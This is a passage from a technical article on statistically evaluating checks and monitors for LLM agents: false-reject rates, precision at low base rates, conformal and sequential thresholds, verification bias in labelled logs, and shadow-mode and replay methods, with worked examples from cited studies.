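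The limit covers a whole run of any length, so the developer can check M after every step without exceeding it. A check that tests each step separately adds a new risk of interrupting a successful run at every step. In the example, a rule that rejected at the first suspicious step would interrupt 88% of successful 20-step runs. Waiting until M reaches 20 interrupts about 2% of them and still stops 62% of failing runs within 20 steps. Other statistics could give the same guarantee, but in failing runs the logarithm of M grows faster on average than theirs.

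In practice nobody knows the two probability distributions. Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step on labelled runs to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far. They convert this estimate to odds of failure and divide by the prior odds of failure to estimate M. But the estimated M is not exactly a fair game, so the threshold of 1/α loses its guarantee.

Their recommended version therefore sets the threshold from data. It takes a separate set of successful runs, records the highest M reached in each, and picks a value near the top of that list. This resembles Dubey's way of setting a threshold, with an added margin for sampling error. Because of the margin, the method needs at least n successful runs, where (1 − α)^n ≤ δ and δ is the accepted risk that the threshold comes out too low. With α and δ both at 5%, n is 59. With fewer runs, the method sets an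 infinite threshold and never rejects anything.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using models that are now old. The table gives their results on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, with the limit at 40%. The precision column is calculated from the other two columns, assuming an agent that fails in 2% of runs.

| Method | Successful runs rejected | Failing runs rejected | Precision at 2% |
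|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% | 2.8% |
| Estimated M, threshold of 1/α relaxed at the last step | 41% | 84% | 4.0% |
| Estimated M, threshold set from data | 31% | 78% | 4.9% |
| Raw score, threshold set from data | 12% | 36% | 5.8% |

Both methods with a threshold set from data stayed within the limit, and the one using M caught more than twice as many failing runs. It did so by coming closer to the limit, so its alarms would be slightly less precise. A limit of 40% is far too loose for most deployments. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping runs early saved 16% of the tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one correct answer in seven.

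Accurate probabilities don't by themselves limit false rejections. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a judge gives 990 of 1,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other ten a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. Each group contains about five successes, so a rule that rejects every run with a chance of 1% or less rejects about half of the successful runs.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of wager with readable rules in place of scores, such as a rule that fires when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The evidence total rises when a rule fires and falls when it doesn't, and the system intervenes when the total reaches 1/α. In a test on a small coding agent that solved only 18% of its tasks, the system saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of finished outputs that were correct to 22%, but it also stopped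 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These figures imply that it stopped about 30% of the failing runs. Those rates may be acceptable for an agent that usually fails, but for an agent that fails in 2% of runs, they would give a precision of about 4%.

### A single calibrated threshold

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simpler design. Their monitor rejects a run the first time its safety score falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, they take n labelled successful runs and raise it as far as they can while keeping

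(successful runs rejected + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 successful runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold can rise until it would have rejected nine of them. The calculation adds 1 for the next run, which might also be a false alarm, giving 10 out of 200. This procedure, called conformal risk control, keeps the false-reject rate per run within the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version adds a margin so that the limit holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets.

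The main test used mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right, and a Mistral model got 26% right. A separate model scored each step. Both versions of the single threshold stayed within their limits, and so did E-valuator with a threshold set from data. With the fixed threshold of 1/α, E-valuator exceeded the limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral model. These were the tightest limits tested and the closest to practical use.

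The stricter single threshold caught about as many wrong answers as the data-based E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the answer. Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite, with single thresholds catching fewer failures and usually later. One reason may be that Schirmer and colleagues measure delay only over the wrong answers a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. The two groups also used different scoring models, and the quality of the score matters a great deal. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the answering model's own word probabilities, sensitivity at a 30% limit fell from over 90% to around 50%. On two sets of harmful conversations, each method did better on one. It remains unclear which method is better, but the single threshold is easier to build and doesn't need a classifier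 for each step.

Both methods assume that future runs resemble the calibration runs. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new run with a calibration run would not change the probabilities. *ConfGuard* (2026), on agents that plan machine maintenance, says that whole runs must match, including their length and mix of operating conditions. It also says that a 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration runs. With 18, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed is 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the threshold rejects none of them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots with a threshold that changes from step to step, says its limit holds only approximately on tasks that are not in the calibration set.

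Neither method limits the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of successful runs and 80% of failing ones. Its precision is 78% if 18% of runs fail, 25% if 2% fail, and 3% if 0.2% fail. Good ranking doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on four sets of agent tasks in which monitors ranked runs well but did not give usable first warnings at low false-alarm rates.

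### Asking a second check to confirm

A developer can also send each alarm to a second check and act only if both reject the step. In the running example, suppose the second check has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-reject rate of 0.10, and errs independently of the first. It confirms about 86 of the 95 true alarms and 99 of the 990 false ones, so precision rises from 8.8% to 46%. In the odds form, the two likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds are 1/99 × 9.5 × 9 ≈ 0.86, or about 86 true alarms for every 100 false ones.

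The extra check also discards nine or ten true alarms, so the number of missed errors rises from 5 to about 14. But it runs only on the 1,085 rejected steps, so the developer can use a slow or expensive one.

The gain shrinks quickly if the two checks tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check wrongly confirms half of the first check's false alarms, 495 remain and precision is only 15%. An ordinary test of the second check might not reveal this, because its overall false-reject rate is still 10% if it also rejects 495 of the 8,910 correct steps that the first check accepts. The developer has to measure the second check's false-reject rate on correct steps that the first check has already rejected. Using two prompts to the same model as the two checks is an obvious risk, because both may reject a correct step for the same bad reason.

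Using one check to confirm another's alarms works well when the two raise different false alarms but catch the same errors. Dubey's statistical monitor and model judge don't meet the second condition. The judge rarely catches corrupted tool results, so using it to confirm the monitor's alarms would discard most of the real alarms about them.

Kim and colleagues measured how much the rule for combining checks matters. They searched for each reference's title in three databases, Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, and applied three rules to the same search results. The precision column is calculated for a 2% base rate.

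| Rule | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reject if any database has no match | 0.835 | 0.729 | 2.3% |
| Reject if at least two have no match | 0.417 | 0.201 | 4.1% |
| Reject only if all three have no match | 0.251 | 0.049 | 9.5% |

Each database lacks many genuine papers, so on average a single search failed to match about a third of the valid references. Rejecting a reference only when all three searches failed cut the false-reject rate to a fifteenth, but it also lost 70% of the detections, because a title search can't detect a real title with the wrong authors.

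### Sending on only the uncertain cases

The same group's two-stage checker uses its second stage differently, only for references that the first stage leaves undecided. The first stage is a rule-based tool that compares each reference with database records and accepts it, rejects it or leaves it undecided. The second is a language model that can make up to five lookups. On the benchmark's 1,119 references, the rule-based tool accepted 498, rejected 384 and left 237 undecided. In the results below, a reference that neither stage could resolve counts as rejected.

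| Checker | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1, free to call the tool | 0.980 | 0.470 | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to call the tool | 0.990 | 0.431 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.1, given the tool's findings every time | 0.843 | 0.144 | 11% |
| Tool first, then GPT-5.1 | 0.974 | 0.039 | 34% |
| Tool first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% |

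The two-stage versions catch as many faults as the single-stage agents and make less than a tenth as many false rejections. Giving the model the tool's findings as advice works less well, because the model often overrides them. The tool alone catches 98.5% of references with swapped author lists, but GPT-5.1 catches only 48% when given the tool's findings.

Sonnet, the second-stage model, contributed very little to this result. It cleared only two of the 237 references it received, marked 151 as faulty, and left 84 unresolved, which also counted as rejected. Rejecting all 237 without consulting a model would have scored almost the same, because the tool had already accepted nearly all the valid references, leaving at most 21 among the 237.

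In a test on biomedical references, the tool left 71% of the valid ones undecided, so the model had to judge them. Together, the two stages caught 97.5% of the faults but rejected 18.9% of the valid references. If 2% of references were faulty, the precision would be about 10%.

Kim and colleagues treat the main results as an upper bound, as they do for the tool alone, because the benchmark's categories partly mirror the tool's own tests. On a held-out set from the same source, the false-reject rate of the version with Sonnet rose to 5.8%, which would lower its precision to 26%. The single-stage agents, however, can do better than they do in the table. On 341 references that ChatGPT had written for an earlier study, GPT-5.1 with optional access to the tool rejected only 4.5% of the valid ones. These were journal articles that the tool could verify cleanly, so the model had few ambiguous findings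 to misread.

### Rules with almost no false alarms

A check that almost never rejects good work can inspect every step and stop a run on its own. Dubey looked for such checks in a study of 2,823 runs by agents built with three software frameworks on three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In many runs, Dubey introduced a fault, such as a corrupted tool result or a change of goal, at a known step. In others, the agents failed without an introduced fault.

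In the comparison described earlier, the rule on stated totals caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 good runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and wrongly rejected 17% of good runs. Adding a rule that checks whether the agent made every required tool call let the rules together catch 96% of failures, still with no false alarms.

Dubey had written the rules after inspecting failures in those runs, so the result could have been too favourable. Dubey therefore collected 120 new runs and applied the rules unchanged. The total rule caught 54% of failures, the two rules together caught 93%, and neither rejected any of the 64 good runs.

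The total rule raised no false alarms in 63 good runs, but at 95% confidence its true false-reject rate could be as high as 4.6%, by a calculation explained in the next section. If 2% of runs fail, the rule's precision is 100% at a false-reject rate of zero and 21% at 4.6%. The monitor's precision, calculated from its measured rates, would be about 6%. The rule is therefore very probably the better check, but 63 good runs are too few to tell whether most of its alarms would be real. The 64 good runs in the new sample leave almost the same uncertainty.

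Another of Dubey's rules has much stronger evidence. It rejects any tool result, such as a garbled record, that doesn't match a form the tool can return. It raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 0.16%. It caught 46% of the failures from corrupted results, nearly always within one step. If 2% of runs had corrupted results, at least 85% of its alarms would be real. It can't detect a wrong value in the right format, and apart from some looping runs it caught none of the other faults Dubey introduced.

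Low false-reject rates also make it safer to act on alarms automatically. When the rules on totals and required calls flagged a run, Dubey returned it to its last fact-gathering step, told the agent which check had failed and let it continue. This repaired 45% of the failures, compared with 16% when the agent tried again without being told. The success rate rose from 52% to 73%. The rules had not flagged any correct runs, so the repairs did not harm any.

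A developer can let several rules of this kind stop a run independently, because their combined false-reject rate is at most the sum of their individual rates, which are small. If the statistical monitor could also stop runs on its own, the combination would reject at least the 17% of good runs that the monitor rejects. If 2% of runs failed, the combination's precision would be at most about 10%, even if it caught every failure. The monitor's alarms would therefore need confirmation before they stopped a run.

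## Estimating the false-reject rate from logged runs

Dubey could count false alarms because the study established which runs had failed. An operator of a real agent starts with a log of verdicts but no labels. Labelling all 10,000 steps of the example log would take about 830 hours at five minutes a step. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen steps is enough to estimate the false-reject rate to within about half a percentage point, but it leaves the sensitivity almost unknown.

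### What to log

The log has to contain the rejected output, because nobody can decide later whether a rejection was right without seeing it. Logging software may not keep it by default. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines an event for the result of a check in its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*. The event has fields for the check's name, score, verdict and explanation, and for the response that the check examined. Storing the text of inputs and outputs is optional, and OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to contain personal data. Without the text, a reviewer could see that the check rejected a refund call, but not that the call was for €120.

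Each record also needs the check's version, the task type, a run identifier, and the step's place in the run. The standard event has no field for the version, so the developer has to add one. If somebody tightens a rule halfway through a month, that month's log covers two different checks, and the average false-reject rate may not match the rate of either one. The record should also include the messages and tool results that came before the step, since a reviewer can't tell that €120 is wrong without seeing that the eligibility tool authorised €108.

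*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a log for the check that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. For every interaction, the log records the decision, the agent, the policy version, the delay and the final outcome. Each policy in force is a frozen copy, so later edits can't change what an old version number refers to. Uber stores the text of only a sample of interactions, partly redacted, and deletes it after a fixed period. The sample can still be used to estimate error rates as long as it is random and the log records each interaction's probability of being included.

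### Sampling and weighting the labels

The developer splits the log by verdict and draws a random sample from each part. A single random sample of 500 steps from the whole log would contain only about 54 rejected steps, and about five errors among them. Sampling the two parts separately lets the developer look at many more rejections. Each sample has to be random, because steps that a customer complained about or an engineer noticed don't represent the rest. The person labelling a step should not see the check's verdict, because it could sway them.

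Suppose the developer labels 200 of the 1,085 rejected steps and finds 18 wrong, then labels 300 of the 8,915 accepted steps and finds none wrong. Each labelled rejection represents 1,085 / 200 ≈ 5.4 steps in the log, and each labelled acceptance represents 8,915 / 300 ≈ 29.7. Multiplying the label counts by these weights gives estimates for the full log.

| | Steps in log | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
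|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejected | 1,085 | 200 | 18 | 98 | 987 |
| Accepted | 8,915 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 8,915 |

The estimated false-reject rate is 987 / (987 + 8,915), or 10.0%. The estimated precision is 18 / 200, or 9.0%, and the estimated base rate is 98 / 10,000, or about 1%. All three are close to the true values of 10%, 8.8% and 1%.

This method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used it to test a model that searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. With only 15 labels in one group of reports, a single mislabelled report would have had a weight above 300 and accounted for most of the estimated false positives. The study therefore labelled extra reports where one mistake could distort the estimate most.

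Some steps will be too unclear to label. The developer can calculate the rates twice, counting these steps first as correct and then as wrong. If ten of the 182 rejected steps counted as correct were unclear, counting them as wrong instead would raise the estimated precision from 9% to 14% but lower the false-reject rate only from 10.0% to 9.5%.

### Why the false-reject rate is easier to estimate than sensitivity

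The other 8,615 accepted steps could still contain errors, even though the 300 sampled had none. If a share q of the accepted steps were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be about (1 − q)^300, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. At 95% confidence, the accepted steps could therefore include up to 89 errors. The table shows how much these missed errors would matter, holding the estimate for the rejected steps at 98 errors.

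| Errors among accepted steps | False-reject rate | Sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.97% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 9.98% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 10.00% | 0.77 |
| 89 | 10.06% | 0.52 |
| 500 | 10.50% | 0.16 |

The last row is far outside the range consistent with the labels, and even there the false-reject rate is only half a percentage point higher. Sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.52 to 1.

Both rates can be written in terms of the alarm rate a, the precision p and the base rate π:

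false-reject rate = a(1 − p) / (1 − π)

sensitivity = ap / π

The log gives the alarm rate exactly. Hidden errors raise π, in this case from about 1% to at most 1.9%. At that limit, 1 − π falls only from 0.99 to 0.98, but π nearly doubles, which nearly halves the sensitivity. An error in the precision p has a similar effect. Because about nine in ten rejections are false, an error of a few percentage points is small relative to 1 − p but large relative to p.

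A developer can estimate the false-reject rate without labelling any accepted steps if errors are known to be rare. If at most 5% of all steps are wrong, the formula gives a rate between 9.9% and 10.4%. Even without labels, the alarm rate is close to an upper limit on the false-reject rate, because the check can't wrongly reject more steps than it rejects in total. If a check rejects only 100 steps in 10,000, the developer can label all 100.

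There is no such shortcut for estimating sensitivity. The example log contains five misses, and a sample of 300 accepted steps would include none of them 84% of the time. A single miss in the sample would represent about 30 steps and lower the estimated sensitivity from 1 to 0.77. A useful estimate takes far more labels, and finding misses uses a large part of the labelling budget.

### Labelling only what the check rejects

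Developers often have labels for the rejected steps already, because somebody has to review the alarms. Calculating every rate from these labelled steps alone gives badly wrong results. With only the 200 rejections labelled, all 182 correct steps in the data were rejected, so the false-reject rate seems to be 100%. The sensitivity also seems to be 100%, because the data contain no accepted errors. Adding the 300 accepted steps without weighting them still gives a false-reject rate of 182 / 482, or 38%, almost four times the true figure.

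In medicine, this problem is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes described it in 1983. Doctors tend to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was positive, so these patients are overrepresented among those whose true condition is known. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes verification bias as closely related to the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. Machine-learning researchers have used that term since a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

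Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 invented patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 / 60, or 58%. Scaling up the biopsy results in each group to cover the whole group gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%. Begg and Greenes proposed this correction, which is the same calculation as for the agent log.

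The correction assumes that, among items with the same verdict, the ones to be labelled are chosen at random. This is often untrue in hospitals, where a doctor may order a biopsy for reasons that aren't in the data. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that the data can't be used to test this assumption. They add that precision remains unbiased if labelling depends only on the verdict, but may be biased if it also depends on something else. For instance, a developer who reviews only the rejections that customers protested about would probably overestimate the proportion of false alarms. But a developer can make the assumption true more easily than a hospital can, by using a random number generator to choose which steps to label.

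Even with random selection, a few misses can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. In Cronin and Vickers's example, five of the 40 patients with normal scans had the disease, which gives a corrected sensitivity of 57%. It would be 77% with two such patients, 87% with one, and 100% with none. The formula is correct in each case, but chance alone could easily change the count by a few patients.

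A related mistake is to use a different standard for each verdict. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a quick test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were due an X-ray and those who tested negative a phone call about a week later. A phone call can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. When de Groot and colleagues used only X-ray results and corrected for the missing ones, a negative test was less reliable than in the original figures and fell short of the 97% its users wanted. An agent operator makes the same mistake by having people read the rejected steps but counting accepted steps as correct unless a customer complains. Most of the false successes that Advani found would count as correct under that standard, at least at first.

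### Confidence intervals and the meaning of zero

A different random sample of 200 rejections might have contained 14 errors or 23. The textbook 95% interval for a share p̂ of n items is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n). For 18 errors out of 200, this gives 5.0% to 13.0%. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is worst when the share is near zero. For no errors in 300 steps, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the sample rules out any misses.

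The Wilson interval behaves better. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 200, this gives a precision between 5.8% and 13.8%, so the 1,085 rejections contain between 63 and 149 errors. This uncertainty has little effect on the false-reject rate, which is between 9.5% and 10.4% even allowing for up to 89 missed errors among the accepted steps. Sensitivity is even more uncertain than precision. It is about 0.41 if the rejections contain only 63 errors and the accepted steps contain 89.

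If none of n items shows the event, a simpler method called the rule of three gives an upper 95% limit on its rate of about 3/n. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance that all n items were clean. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table applies the rule to checks that rejected none of a set of correct items.

| Correct items, none rejected | False-reject rate could be as high as |
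|---:|---:|
| 4 | 53% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 63 | 4.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,825 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The rule is poor for very small samples, giving 75% instead of 53% for four items. The rows for 63 and 1,825 items are for Dubey's rules on stated totals and on malformed tool results. The row for 27 applies to *Counting the Uncounted*, whose model wrongly flagged none of 27 reports labelled as not involving pregnancy. *Counting the Uncounted* notes that a perfect score on so few reports limits the false-positive rate only loosely. Because the reports had unequal weights, 10.5% is only a rough guide. Some people instead quote the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is about 3.7/n in general and 3.6% for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs.

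To show that a check's false-reject rate is below 0.1%, a developer would have to run it on about 3,000 correct items without a single rejection. This is much easier with a log than with a test set, because a log already contains thousands of steps, nearly all of them correct.

### Steps from the same run

These intervals describe the log itself. Developers usually want to know how the check will behave on future runs, and for that it matters how similar the steps within a run are. In the earlier example of clustered alarms, a tenth of clean runs had far more false alarms than the rest, so the overall rate in a log of 500 runs depends heavily on how many of these high-alarm runs the log happens to include.

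A formula from survey statistics, Kish's design effect, measures the loss of information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, gives it as

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

where n̄ is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between two items in the same group. In the clustered example ρ is 0.25, so for runs of 20 steps the design effect is 1 + 0.25 × 19 = 5.75. The 10,000 steps therefore contain about as much information on the false-reject rate as 1,740 independent ones. Treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points when predicting the rate on future runs. The right margin is 1.4 points.

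*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that can be computed directly from the data, without a separate estimate of ρ. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of items in the same group. The term is positive when both items are above the average or both are below it. If all verdicts in a run were identical, the whole run would count as one observation.

Developers can also use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of single observations. For the example log, the developer would draw 500 runs at random from the 500 in the log, allowing repeats, keep all the steps and labels of each run drawn, and recalculate the weights and the false-reject rate. They would repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting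 rates. Resampling single steps would break up the awkward runs and make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Resampling can't help if the developer found no misses, because every resampled log also has none and the bootstrap always reports a sensitivity of exactly 1. The rule of three is still usable, but it has to count independent items. Suppose the developer labelled every step in 17 runs, including roughly 300 accepted steps, and found no misses. If misses tend to occur together, the safe conclusion is that up to 16% of runs could contain one, because the sample holds only 17 runs. Labelling 300 steps chosen at random from across the log avoids this problem for the log itself, but reading one step from each of many runs takes longer than reading a run from start to finish. GYROval cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for the usual corrections to work well.

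### What enforcement removes from the log

A check that blocks the outputs it rejects changes the data that the developer needs to evaluate it. The agent typically tries again after a rejection, and many systems keep only the version that passed. In those systems, the log contains only accepted outputs, so a reviewer can't see which outputs were wrongly rejected.

A retry can pass even when the first attempt was correct. The agent may have written another correct answer that the check happened to accept, or reworded a correct answer until it passed. In the example, 89% of all steps pass the check. If retries pass at the same rate, 967 of the 1,085 rejected steps would have a successful retry. Counting these as caught errors would give an estimated precision of 89%, when the true figure is 8.8%.

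Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, show how often a second attempt can succeed even when nothing has changed. They study failed runs of agents in a simulated back office, where another model picks one action to replace and the agent then continues from that point. To measure the replacement's effect, they also restart the run with the agent's original action and subtract the success rate of these restarts from the success rate with the replacement. They began with 78 runs on which the agent failed repeatedly, but discarded 16 because the agent succeeded in more than a fifth of the restarts with its original action. On those tasks, a success after a rejection would not show that the rejected action had caused the failure.

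If each rejection ends the run, the log also omits every step that would have followed. In the example, stopping at the first alarm would cut the average run from 20 steps to about eight, and only about one run in nine would reach its last step. The log would then contain many lookups but very few final replies, so its average false-reject rate could be a poor estimate of the rate for replies.

The missing outcomes also cause problems when a model is retrained. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a model retrained after its predecessor had been blocking payments for a year. The new model did much worse than the first, although its designers had changed only the dates of the data. Most of the obvious fraud was missing from the new data because Stripe had blocked it and never learned how those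 payments would have turned out.

### Four ways to get the missing outcomes

Shadow mode, in which the check records verdicts but nobody acts on them, disrupts the agent least. The log then contains complete runs, including everything that followed each would-be rejection. However, real errors also go ahead, and in the example log an active check would have stopped 95 of them. Shadow mode is therefore easiest to justify when the check is new and the agent already runs without it, or when another safeguard remains active.

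Uber tries each new policy in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, then enforces it on a limited scale before making it fully active. Pal and colleagues compare the new policy's decisions with those of the current policy, but they do not count disagreements as errors, since either policy could be wrong. People decide the correct outcome in cases where a separate model judge disagrees with the check. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because mistakes that both make would otherwise go unnoticed.

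If the check has to stay active, the developer can keep each rejected output and label it later. This is enough when a reviewer can tell from the record whether the rejection was correct, as with the €120 refund. It doesn't reduce safety, and it works for actions too dangerous to allow through as an experiment. But the developer can't learn what would have happened next, such as whether an unusual reply would have satisfied the customer.

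For low-stakes rejections, the developer can estimate how many are wrong by letting a random sample go ahead. In an example from Manapat's talk, Stripe scores a million payments, of which 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked. Stripe lets a random 5% of those through and waits to see which ones the cardholders dispute. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate. Each represents 20 payments scoring above 50, so that group contains about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. Stripe can observe the outcomes of all payments scoring below 50, of which 10,000 are fraudulent and 890,000 legitimate. The estimated precision is therefore 80%, the sensitivity is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%, and the false-reject rate is 20,000 / 910,000, or 2.2%.

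Manapat recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, which are almost certainly fraudulent. Each outcome is then weighted by one divided by the probability of letting that payment through, so the system must log this probability along with the original and actual decisions. Letting more payments through narrows the margin of error but allows more fraud. In the agent example, releasing 5% of rejected steps would let through about 54, of which about five would be wrong. If the developer releases only low-stakes steps, the estimate applies only to those.

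The release has to be random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers a system that advises doctors against ordering laboratory tests whose results it can predict. The paper proposes withholding some alerts at random to see how those tests turn out. But when a doctor orders a test despite an alert, the method treats the result as missing, because the doctor may have known something the model didn't. Similarly, if a user approves some of the actions that a coding agent's check has blocked, those actions are not a fair sample of the check's rejections.

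The fourth method is to replay the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state just before the rejected step. The developer lets the original action go ahead in an isolated copy and watches the outcome, without putting any customer at risk. In *RippleCP* (2026), a study of programming agents, checkpoints averaged 14 megabytes and took an average of 4.4 seconds to save and 9.7 seconds to restore. The checkpoints held files and the agent's conversation, but not running processes or open tool sessions.

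Details missing from the copy can change the result. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs from an old set of agent tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They repeated the recorded actions exactly and compared the printed text, the database changes and the final test results. Only 42 runs matched, but 68 did when they reset the random number generator before every action. Most of the mismatches were harmless differences in printed text. When only database changes and test results were compared, 66 runs matched without the resets and 70 matched with them.

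But in one run that passed all the comparisons under both methods, the replays held different login tokens. After the same additional logout command, a request using an earlier token succeeded in one replay and failed in the other. A replay can therefore appear to match the original run up to the rejected step and still diverge afterwards. Before using a replay as a label, a developer should restart the run several times, and also replay some accepted steps to see how often replays fail for reasons unrelated to the step.

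### A deployment with rules fixed in advance

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes using one of these methods, shadow mode, during a very quiet period. Wu's personal-assistant agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its user daily summaries. It had once turned an ordinary error page into a confident report about a crisis at an AI company. An earlier study of the same system, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), examined 22 incidents and found that a person reading the output had discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Wu therefore built an automatic observer to look for fabricated content like the crisis report. The observer checks each output against five fixed rules. When a rule fires, a model judge must support the flag with an exact quote from the output or drop it.

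The people who build a check usually want it to succeed, so Wu pre-registered the rules for judging the deployment before looking at the data. The observer could move from shadow mode to enforcement only if it had no recurring false alarm left unfixed, had either caught a real failure or raised no alarms, and added almost no overhead on clean days. Wu also pre-registered a second set of rules for which days would count and how to classify each alarm.

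The first live run produced a systematic false alarm. A rule meant to catch repeated filler text fired on a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. With enforcement on, the rule would have fired every day and lowered the system's quality scores. Wu corrected the rule the same day. The registered shadow period began the next day and ran for 26 days without an alarm, so that result applies only to the corrected version.

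Preparing the switch to enforcement also exposed two faults that would have spoiled the evaluation without showing up in the observer's error rates. The observer's test suite had been writing fake failures into the production log about three times a day for roughly two months, and the setting meant to turn on enforcement never reached the program.

Enforcement then ran for 12 recorded days without an alarm. Precision was 0 / 0, so Wu reported it as undefined. The rules were meant to prevent anyone from claiming 100% precision because there had been no false alarms.

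The absence of alarms does give some information about the false-alarm rate. If clean days are independent and each has the same chance of a false alarm, 12 clean days without one put the upper limit on that chance at 22%, and adding the 26 shadow days lowers it to 7.6%. Wu later counted 56 more daily records without an alarm but left them out of the results, because the rules required announcing a new cut-off date before reading the data. By then Wu had also added a sixth rule to the observer, so those records don't all come from the same version.

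The offline tests were too small to add much. The observer rejected none of four clean outputs, which is compatible with a false-reject rate as high as 53%. It caught all six known failures that Wu had based its rules on, but none of four invented failures of kinds it was not designed to catch. The four misses are not encouraging, but they are also compatible with a sensitivity of up to 53% on new kinds of failure.

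Wu acknowledges that the quiet period could mean either that there were no failures to catch or that the observer can't catch them. Labelling a random sample of the accepted outputs would help distinguish these explanations, but only for failures visible in the text. Of the 24 past incidents Wu labelled, 16 left no trace in anything the user received.

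## What labels cost and which steps to label

Labelling a random sample of accepted steps is the most direct way to find out what a check misses, but nearly all the labels go to correct steps. In the example log, the 8,915 accepted steps contain 5 errors, or one in 1,783. Random labelling therefore takes about 1,800 labels for each miss found, or roughly 150 hours at five minutes a label. A sample of 1,800 still has a 32% chance of containing no misses. Finding an error among the rejected steps takes about 11 labels, or just under an hour.

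### How long a label takes and how often it is wrong

A reviewer who knows the task can realistically label a short run in five minutes. *Memento No More* (2025), which trains agents using human hints, gives that figure for reading a failed run and identifying the mistake. Reviewing code took longer in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), where reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on a piece of model-written code.

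Accepted steps may also take longer to label than rejected ones. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had data scientists review agent runs in which a model judge had flagged at least one error. The reviewers only had to decide whether each flag was right, which took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run. Pisupati and colleagues left out runs without a flag because reviewers would have had to search them for errors. If an accepted step took ten minutes to label instead of five, finding each miss would take about 300 hours.

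Labelling mistakes matter more when misses are rare. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one correct step in 1,000 as an error. In 1,783 accepted steps, that produces nearly two false misses for each real one. Mahmud (2026) encountered this problem in *RTLReviewBench* when testing language models as reviewers of hardware designs. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half the bugs the models seemed to miss. A second person should therefore recheck every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are so few.

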